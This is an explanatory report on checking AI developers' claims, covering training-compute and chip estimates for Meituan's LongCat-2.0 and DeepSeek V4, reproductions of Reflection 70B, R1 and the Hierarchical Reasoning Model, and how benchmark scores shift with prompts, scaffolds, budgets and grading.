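Chipmakers' output limits how many chips a developer could have bought. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output for the year to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, mainly because high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is in short supply. Among the smaller Chinese makers, Cunningham reports that Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, while Biren has disclosed just over 10,000 in use. If a developer claimed to have 50,000 Biren chips, an outsider could reasonably doubt it without seeing the cluster.

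### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released a language model called LongCat-2.0. The company said it was the first model with over a trillion parameters to be trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips (The Standard, *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). If true, the claim matters for American export controls, which are meant to keep Chinese developers from getting the best chips.

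Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, is less specific than the company's announcement. In the card, Meituan says it used "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialised AI chips with fast connections between them, but it does not give the chip's name, its maker or the number used. The card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training over "millions of accelerator-days". An accelerator-day is one AI chip running for one day.

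Cunningham tested the claim in four steps. The first was the operation count:

- 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about three times the figure for V3.

The second step was to identify the chip. According to TechRadar, Meituan had said that memory was its main bottleneck because each chip had substantially less than Nvidia's H800. The H800 has 80 GB, so Cunningham excluded Huawei's 910C (128 GB) and 950 series (112 to 144 GB). That left the older 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

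The third step, converting operations into chip time, required two assumptions. Cunningham assumed a utilisation of 30%, because Huawei had reported that figure for training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. He also assumed that the cluster made progress only 40% to 75% of the time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays. His main estimate was 1.7 million accelerator-days, which he divided by 50,000 chips to get about 33 days.

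| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | about 48 billion | Meituan |
| Training tokens | more than 35 trillion | Meituan |
| Number of chips | more than 50,000 | Meituan |
| Memory per chip | well below 80 GB | Meituan |
| Type of chip | 910B or similar | Cunningham's inference |
| Utilisation | 30% | Cunningham's assumption, from a Huawei model |
| Share of time making progress | 40–75% | Cunningham's assumption |
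| Chip time | 1.7 million accelerator-days | Cunningham's calculation |
| Length of the run | about 33 days | Cunningham's calculation |

The 33 days is near the optimistic end of the range these assumptions give. At a peak speed of 3.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, which is about right for a 910B, the run would take 35 days if it made progress 75% of the time and 65 days if it made progress 40% of the time.

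#### Which Huawei chip?

Cunningham may have been wrong to exclude the 910C. A 910C consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and each die has its own 64 GB of memory. Engineers give its memory either per package or per die. A hardware table in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 49,152 GB for 384 chips, or 128 GB each. But *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that trained models on 910Cs, gives 64 GB for each one. If Meituan also counted per die, its chips could have been 910Cs and still had less memory than an H800.

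Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported that Meituan named no supplier but said it had used HCCL, Huawei's communication library. That makes Huawei by far the most likely maker of the chips. Meituan also described superpods of up to 48 machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system has 48 servers containing 384 910C chips, according to Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*. Meituan is therefore at least as likely to have used the 910C as the 910B.

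Counting 910C dies instead of 910Bs would hardly change Cunningham's estimate of the training time, because one 910C die is about as fast as a 910B. But 50,000 dies are only 25,000 packaged 910Cs, so anyone comparing Meituan's claim with Huawei's production could be wrong by a factor of two.

Announcements from chipmakers don't help identify the hardware used for training. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) noted that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX had all confirmed that their chips support LongCat-2.0. This support means only that the finished model can run on those chips. Meituan also publishes instructions for running it on GPUs.

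#### Feasible, but not confirmed

Meituan also said that the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day when running steadily, according to 杨 (2026) in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. At that rate, the run's 35 trillion tokens would take about 35 days, whichever chip was used. This agrees with Cunningham's estimate and with *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), Tabbit's summary of Meituan's technical blog, which gives the duration as more than a month. The phrase "millions of accelerator-days" fits a little less well, since two million would take 50,000 chips 40 days.

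The daily rate also implies a utilisation:

- 6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each chip

That is 22% of the peak speed of a 910B or of one 910C die. Huawei reported 30% for its own model on a much smaller cluster, so a lower figure is expected here and does not look suspicious.

Cunningham called Meituan's account "technically feasible and internally consistent", and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. Every disclosed number in the calculation comes from Meituan, and the rest are assumptions. As with V3, outsiders can confirm only the parameter count. If Meituan had done part of the training on Nvidia chips without disclosing it, the arithmetic would be the same. The test would be stricter if Meituan had published the exact duration, utilisation and failure rate. It said it had cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised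 utilisation by a factor of 1.5, but gave no starting figure for either.

Someone who found the cluster could use its electricity supply to infer how Meituan was counting its chips. At the power consumption Cunningham estimates for Huawei chips, 25,000 packaged 910Cs would draw about 36 MW and 50,000 would draw about 72 MW.

### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. The evidence for Ascend use differs between serving (running the finished model for customers), post-training and pre-training, so these reports alone don't justify saying that V4 was "trained on Huawei chips" without qualification.

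The claim that DeepSeek used Chinese chips to serve V4 has the strongest support. Both companies said that V4 would work on Ascend chips, and Shen reported that DeepSeek relied on Chinese chips to serve the larger version, V4-Pro. Shen also wrote that DeepSeek used them only for that purpose, which conflicts with the Reuters report.

There is good evidence that Huawei chips can handle post-training. In July 2026, *SLAI T-Rex* described how the Shenzhen team had further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. Utilisation was only 11.67% with publicly available software. The team raised it to 34.22% by changing how it split the model across chips, moving some data to ordinary memory and rewriting the slowest parts of the code. Meta's utilisation was similar when it trained Llama 3.1 on Nvidia chips.

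The Shenzhen institute's result shows that post-training V4 on 910Cs is practical, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek did so. The institute was working with a model that DeepSeek had already trained. The low starting point may count slightly against V4 having been developed on these chips. The largest single delay in the calculations came from the backward pass of V4's sparse attention, a method in which the model uses only part of the preceding text. The chips' arithmetic units sat mostly idle during this step. DeepSeek would have had to solve this problem before pre-training V4 on 910Cs, though it could have done so and kept the code private.

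No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek trains in the FP8 number format, which makes the 910C an unlikely choice. The 950 series supports FP8, but one version, the 950DT, was not due until late 2026, long after V4's release. Cunningham's impression is that DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

#### The leaked transcript

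In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript then circulated online. In it, he reportedly says that DeepSeek has been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, and mentions the 950 series. Cunningham cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was reportedly frustrated that the discussions had become public. That suggests a real leak, but it doesn't authenticate the transcript or any particular number in it.

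The numbers are at least plausible. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 of the 910C chips would match 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's on 16-bit arithmetic. For the 950 series, the ratio is between 4.5 and 5.1 to one, which gives 3,100 to 3,600. The reported 4,000 lies between the two ranges. The comparison suits serving, which depends mostly on how fast a chip can move data through its memory. Training depends more on arithmetic and on communication across the whole cluster, and Cunningham estimates a ratio for training of eight or ten to one against Nvidia's GB300. At that ratio, 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

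Cunningham also estimated that the fleet could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran V4-Flash, the smaller version of the model, while DeepSeek's customers used between 3 and 10 trillion. The fleet could therefore serve those customers and handle much of the post-training, because reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating answers.

If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek had a large number of Huawei chips, but the transcript doesn't show what they were for. The fleet is large enough for pre-training. At Cunningham's estimate of 1.7 million accelerator-days, 16,000 chips would take about 106 days to complete a run the size of LongCat's. But DeepSeek could only have used the chips for training if they were allocated beforehand, and a July statement about chips it had by then doesn't establish that.

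### Why hardware claims are harder to settle than compute totals

A training run takes roughly the same number of operations on any chip. An outsider who knows that a run took exactly 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP still can't tell from that total whether the developer used Huawei chips, Nvidia chips or a mixture.

Renting makes the physical evidence less useful. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in another country, the data centre's owner appears in the purchase records and pays for the electricity. An investigator searching the developer's own buildings would not find those chips. Chips bought through unofficial dealers may be in the developer's own building but not appear under its name in customs data.

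A training run is also hard to identify from power use when it shares a site with other work. By Epoch's formula, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported for V3 would draw about 3 MW. That is 4% of the 73 MW drawn by a fleet of 50,000 H100s, and a meter measuring the whole site's power could not distinguish the training run from customer traffic or a hedge fund's trading models.

Claims that a developer did not use certain chips are the hardest to check. If investigators found Meituan's cluster and counted 50,000 Huawei dies, they would know that the company had enough hardware to train LongCat-2.0 as it described, but they still wouldn't know whether it had used Nvidia chips elsewhere. Finding out would require the developer's own records or monitoring built into the chips, which has been proposed as a way to verify international agreements.

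## Repeating the training and testing the explanation

Calculations and purchase records can show that a training run was possible. To find out whether the method works, another team has to try it. People use the word "reproduction" for three kinds of work, which need different things from the developer:

| What outsiders do | What they need | What a matching result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the released model again | The parameters, the test settings and enough chips to run the model | The model performs as the developer said |
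| Train a new model by the published method | The training data, the code and the compute for a full run | The method works |
| Train two versions, one with the new ingredient and one without | The same, usually for two runs | The ingredient caused the improvement |

Two versions of a model make a controlled comparison if they have the same size, data and number of training tokens and differ only in the ingredient being tested.

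Running a released model is fairly cheap. R1 fits on 16 H100 chips, according to Hugging Face's February 2025 progress report, *Open-R1*, although the company switched to 32 to generate text faster. At $2 per GPU-hour, training V3 again would cost $5.6 million and training Llama 3.1 405B again would cost about $62 million. A controlled comparison at the size of Llama 3.1 405B could cost twice as much. Retraining a released model would produce a copy of something anyone can already download, and it would require the original training data, which developers rarely release.

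For these reasons, outsiders almost never retrain a leading model from scratch. They repeat the cheaper later stages on a base model, which has only been through pre-training, or they test an idea on a much smaller model and hope the result holds for larger ones.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the New York start-up HyperWrite, released a model called Reflection 70B and described it as "the world's top open-source model". Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, quotes his claim that it beat GPT-4o "on every benchmark tested". Shumer said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on artificial examples from another start-up, Glaive, to teach it to look for mistakes in its reasoning before answering. He called this method reflection tuning. The technology site VentureBeat said in *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence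 amid fraud accusations* (2024) that it had reported his scores without testing them because it lacked the time and resources.

Two days later Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, said that Reflection's MMLU score was the same as that of the older Llama 3 70B and well below that of Llama 3.1 70B. If so, fine-tuning had made the model worse. Shumer said that the files had been uploaded incorrectly and that an internal version performed better. He let Artificial Analysis test that version through a private API. It did better, but not as well as he had claimed, and the testers could not confirm which model they were using, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024).

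The upload explanation soon looked weak. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported that new files uploaded to Hugging Face did significantly worse than the private version. Users also found evidence that the API was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Shumer apologised on 10 September. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the benchmark scores, admitted that he couldn't reproduce them but denied that his servers had run another company's model. Shumer had invested in Glaive and had not mentioned this at the release.

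In October Chaudhary published a fuller account, which VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes. He said that a bug in his test code had inflated some scores, particularly in mathematics. He released the parameters, training data, training scripts and test code, along with new scores:

| Benchmark | Subject | Announced | Revised |
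|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA | Science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The bug could explain the mathematics scores, but it doesn't explain why Artificial Analysis's September test put the model level with Llama 3 70B. Chaudhary's revised MMLU score, by contrast, was slightly higher than the announced one. Either the October files differed from the ones Artificial Analysis had tested, or one of the measurements was wrong. Sceptics noted that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model.

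Shumer then tried retraining the model. He used Chaudhary's data and scripts and got far lower scores than announced, according to Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, an automatic summary of his video. The summary is a weak source for the details, but The Decoder also reported his conclusion that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

Outsiders could test the claim within days because Shumer had released the parameters. They could not inspect the server behind the private API, so they could not establish whether it had ever used Claude. Even if they had reproduced the scores, that would not have shown that reflection tuning worked, because the fine-tuning also gave the model new material to learn from. Testing that would have required fine-tuning a second model on the same problems without the self-correction.

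### Repeating R1's reasoning training

When DeepSeek released R1, it described the training method but did not release the data or the training code. By May 2025 other teams had made many attempts to repeat the work, which *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys. The two main approaches were to fine-tune smaller models on worked solutions, often written by R1, and to repeat the reinforcement learning.

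The plan in Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) covered both routes in three steps. Hugging Face would repeat DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models, then the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and finally the whole path from a base model to a finished reasoning model. In May 2025 it announced that it had completed the first step. It had trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 350,000 of R1's solutions. DeepSeek had distilled a model from the same starting point, so Hugging Face could compare the two:

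| Benchmark | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The models perform about equally well. This confirmed that a small model can learn to reason from R1's answers, but it did not test how R1 itself learned to reason. The project's page has no record of the second or third step being completed.

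A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong came closer to testing the reinforcement learning. In *DAPO* (2025), it started from a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had also used in one of its experiments. DeepSeek's version had scored 47% on AIME 2024. The team's first attempt, using the same basic algorithm, reached only 30%. It then added five changes, one after another:

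| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 30% |
| + ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36% |
| + allow larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + penalise answers gradually as they become too long | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42% |
| + skip questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50% |

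The final model beat DeepSeek's with half as many training steps. DeepSeek's result was therefore achievable, but its published description had not been enough to reproduce it. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and at least the batch size was missing at the time. If the team had stopped at 30%, a reader might have concluded that DeepSeek had exaggerated.

The table also gives some idea of which changes mattered, though each gain depends on the changes made before it. Skipping uninformative questions was the last change and added eight points, but it might have added more or less if it had been made first.

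Results also depend on the base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) repeated this kind of training on a range of base models and found that they developed differently. Training failed when the questions were too hard for the model. A failed attempt with one base model is therefore weak evidence against a success with another.

### What a $30 replication leaves out

Pan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *TinyZero* (January 2025) that they had reproduced R1-Zero's training for less than $30. They trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on multiplication problems and the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that the model learned to search for solutions and check its own work.

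The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described Pan's work as a replication of the R1 model, but Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". A small model that can play Countdown is no substitute for R1, and training one cheaply provides no evidence about what DeepSeek spent.

The $30 also leaves out the base model, which came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The usual formula gives a rough idea of what that model cost to train. For every trillion tokens of text, a model with 3 billion parameters needs:

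- 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

At the speed Meta's and DeepSeek's chips achieved in pre-training, this takes about 14,700 GPU-hours, or about $29,000 at $2 an hour. If Alibaba used as much text as DeepSeek did for V3, the base model cost around $435,000 in chip time. The reinforcement learning that Pan and colleagues paid for added very little to that.

Other low figures also leave out the cost of the base model. Hugging Face's progress report mentions Sky-T1-32B-Preview, an early attempt at an open reasoning model, which cost less than $450 to train. That figure covers fine-tuning an existing model, just as DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 excludes the cost of training V3. Such figures are useful to a laboratory that wants to improve a model it can download for free, but they understate the cost of creating a reasoning model from scratch.

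### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A reported score can be accurate even when the developer's explanation for it is wrong. In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published a paper on its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had only 27 million parameters and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient emphasised the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details.

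ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on 100 puzzles that are not available online. The model scored 32%, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The nine-point drop from its score on the public puzzles was on the high side of normal variation, but a model that had merely overfitted to those puzzles could have fallen to 10% or less. ARC Prize considered the result impressive for such a small model. It did not regard the model's 2% score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful progress.

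ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which ones produced the score:

| Change | Effect on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the brain-inspired design with a transformer, the standard design for language models | Within about 5 points of the original |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
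| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

The original design, which had attracted so much attention, contributed little. It had only a small advantage over a transformer with the same number of parameters, even though ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings. Some of that advantage may exist because the original design used more compute.

Revising answers contributed much more. The system fed each answer back into the model, which could improve it or stop. Allowing up to eight rounds instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using this loop in training. A model trained with it scored more than 15 points higher even when it had to answer in a single pass.

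ARC Prize also found that the model had learned less about puzzles in general than its score suggested. Sapient had trained it on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles in the test. The answers it had to produce stayed hidden, so this was not cheating. But leaving out the other 560 training puzzles lowered its score by only 10 points, so most of its performance came from learning the particular puzzles in the test. The model identified each puzzle by a code and could not attempt one whose code was missing from its training data.

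Later work supports this explanation. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to work on the Tiny Recursive Model, which also refines its answers repeatedly but has a single network of about 7 million parameters. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, pointed out that it was unclear how much of this score came from the model's design and how much from extra computing during the test or from assumptions specific to these puzzles.

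### How often developers test their own explanations

ARC Prize could run these experiments because the model was tiny and its code was public. For larger models, the developer is often the only one able to run a controlled comparison. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined how often developers do so. The study covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and 28 of them claim that something about the model's design or training is new. They make 73 such claims:

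| Evidence in the report | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A controlled comparison | 19 | 26% |
| A comparison in which other things also changed | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Eleven of the 28 reports properly tested at least one of their claims, and four tested all of them. Sapient's paper, which was in the sample, included no controlled comparisons for its five claims. DeepSeek's V3 report included them for two of its three claims. Only four of the 40 reports gave results from more than one training run, and all four were from before 2024. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether a small improvement is real or due to chance.

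Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used Hugging Face software library, with each year represented in proportion to its share of the 64. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each report separately and had to support every judgement with a quotation, and a script checked whether the quotation appeared in the text. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements and decided on claims that only one of the first two had listed, but no human has checked the results.

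The first two models agreed moderately on the type of evidence, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grok's judgement decided seven of the 19 controlled comparisons. If all seven were wrong, the share of claims with a controlled comparison would fall from 26% to 16%, so the finding that most claims lack a proper test doesn't depend on them. The sample leaves out models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, which are probably less well tested.

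Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim may still be true. But it is unwise to assume that a new component helps just because a successful model contains it. Türkoğlu cites Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed improvements to the transformer in the same software and found that most did not help.

### What fully open models make possible

Repeating a training run requires at least the data mixture, the number of tokens and the compute. Türkoğlu found that 29 of the 40 reports gave the number of tokens, 12 gave the compute and two described the data well enough for someone else to assemble it. Only one gave all three. The count for data is the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.30. For instance, the coders gave the original OLMo report no credit for its data, although OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had released the dataset itself.

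The only report that disclosed everything was on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the OLMo family. Its developers trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens using 256 H100s for about ten days. That is roughly 61,000 GPU-hours, or $123,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so a well-funded research group could afford to repeat the training. The report also includes a controlled comparison for each of its four claims.

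The OLMo project also publishes versions of its models from different stages of training, and researchers used them to investigate one of the best-known claims about R1. DeepSeek had described an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, when the model seemed to learn to stop and reconsider its work, often after writing "wait". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested V3's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already reconsidered its work before any reinforcement learning. However, outsiders could not tell when this behaviour had begun without earlier versions of V3.

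Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) could answer that question for OLMo-3 in *Inherited, Not Invented*. After the main part of pre-training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. Its developers added examples of step-by-step reasoning in the next stage, and the rate rose to 4.03. Reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5 to almost 13.

Kou and colleagues also examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used "wait". Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still hardly ever used the word. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly increase how often a model uses a word in this way if the base model already does so, but it rarely introduces that use.

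Counting the word "wait" doesn't measure whether a model catches its mistakes, and a model can check its work without writing it. The comparison also shows the stage at which the habit appeared, but not which examples caused it. To test the cause, someone would have to repeat that stage of OLMo-3's training without the reasoning examples. Outside researchers could do this because OLMo-3's data and earlier versions are published, but only DeepSeek could run the experiment on V3.

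## Running the benchmarks again

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which a model tries to fix 500 real problems, mostly bugs, in open-source software. Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 97% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at $1.29 per problem, or about $645 for the whole test. Outsiders can therefore afford to check most self-reported scores. But two careful testers often get different results for the same model, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the developer's score was false.

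### From a question to a headline score

A benchmark score depends on many decisions about how the test is run. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the tester chooses a version of the model and a level of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before answering. The model is told that it can think aloud, run Python code and submit an answer when it is confident. It can use up to a million tokens per problem, but after 660,000 it has to answer. It submits its answer as a short program, and the testing software compares the program's output with the correct answer. The headline score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

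Epoch AI has measured how far some of these choices move a score, and has collected other figures from developers:

| What changed | Model and test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness setting | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| High instead of medium reasoning effort | GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 25% to 27% |
| Ten times the token budget | GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 25% to 29% |
| Best of 32 attempts at each problem instead of one | GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 29% to 46% |
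| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% to 70.2% |
| Scaffold | DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified | 33% to 57.6% |

#### Prompt and scaffold

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, with 198 multiple-choice science questions, but Epoch AI found that four common programs for running it used different prompts or settings. Scores for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, varied by six points. This may be due to chance, since Epoch saw about as much variation when it repeated the test with one program. With only 198 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 77% can easily score three points higher or lower, so a lead of one or two points means little. Developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores do match independent ones.

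The scaffold matters much more when the model has to act as an agent. A scaffold is the tools, prompts and loops around the model, which let it open files, edit code and run programs. DeepSeek reported that R1-0528 scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% with Epoch's tools. They noted that some models often called those tools incorrectly and so failed the task, whether or not they could have fixed the bug.

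The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scores 38.3% with a general command-line scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. OpenAI had reported 54.4%. Most of the 16-point gap between the general-scaffold score and OpenAI's figure therefore came from the scaffold. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored a point below mini with the general scaffold and a point above it with Codex.

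A standard scaffold is better for comparing models, while a developer's own product gives a better idea of what its model can do. A developer can also raise its model's score by adjusting the scaffold to suit a particular test, without making the model more useful.

#### Budget and number of attempts

GPT-5 scored four points higher on FrontierMath with a larger token budget, a bigger gain than the extra tokens alone can easily explain. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 had exceeded the original limit on only 3% of problems, so solving all of those would have added only three points. The rest of the gain may be chance, or the model may work differently when the prompt states a higher limit.

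Testers also change how they run a benchmark. Epoch raised the FrontierMath token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores on that benchmark improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026. Comparing an old score with a new one from the same tester can therefore make a model look better than it is.

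Repeated attempts change what the score measures. In one run, GPT-5 solved 85 of FrontierMath's 290 private problems (29%). Over 32 runs, it solved 134 of them at least once (46%). Most of the gain came early, with 5.4 percentage points added by going from one attempt to two and only 1.5 by going from 16 to 32. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. The 46% is a reasonable estimate of the share of problems within the model's reach, but someone who asks once and can't tell whether the answer is right should expect 29%.

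Epoch had meant to run these tests at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its software selected medium. Independent testers make mistakes too.

#### Access, grading and averaging

Outsiders usually reach a model through a company that hosts it, and faults in the hosting can lower the score. Epoch AI tested open-weight models through various hosts and found that some cut answers short or returned errors. One ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort regardless of what the tester requested. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, in which a second model plays a user who needs help, differed by 23 points between its own way of connecting to the model and the common one. Such faults affect new models most, and that is also when readers most want an independent score. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after its release, ten of the 290 FrontierMath problems kept failing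 for technical reasons, and Epoch marked them wrong, which could have lowered the model's score by up to three points.

The answer key may also be wrong. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In June 2026 it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up but the rankings stayed similar. The old scores were therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much mathematics each could do.

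An automatic grader for programming tests can accept work that a person would reject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would have turned down about half, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR did not regard this as a fundamental limit on the models, which might do better with more careful prompting or feedback from a reviewer. But a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can finish 60% of real tasks.

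Finally, testers leave out tasks that won't run on their computers. OpenAI used 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for some models, while Epoch uses 484. This usually matters little. At most, leaving out 16 tasks raises a score by 3.2 points, if a model solves all 484 and would have failed the rest.

### Picking the best of many configurations

A developer can also try many prompts or settings and report the one that scored highest. Suppose it tries several prompts that are all equally good, each giving the model a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each prompt on a different random set of 200 questions. Chance alone moves each score up or down by about 3.2 points (one standard error). The highest score will on average be:

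| Prompts tried | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 27 | 76.5% |

The highest-scoring prompt is no better than the others and would score about 70% on new questions. In practice, developers test every prompt on the same questions, so the scores tend to rise and fall together and the gain from picking the highest is smaller.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse and measure it on eleven open-weight models. They used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. With the smallest search budget for mathematics, the average difference reached 5.2 points.

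These figures probably overstate the effect of luck. The reference value is a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal, with a prompt that scores ten points higher counting only about 11% more. The winning prompt therefore beats this average partly because it really is better. Zhang and colleagues also chose the winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and repeated this with different halves. Those scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the winner was chosen and scored on the same questions, so luck probably added a little under one point.

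Reporting only the best-scoring configuration can raise a model's score enough to put it ahead of a close competitor, but not enough to explain a gap of ten points. An outsider can remove this effect by testing the chosen configuration on new questions. Finding out how many configurations the developer tried is much harder.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had managed more than about 2%. It released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. A TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana pointed out that this didn't mean OpenAI had lied, because its December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had also said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model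 used a lot of computation while answering.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's result differed from Epoch's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation per problem, or different questions. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

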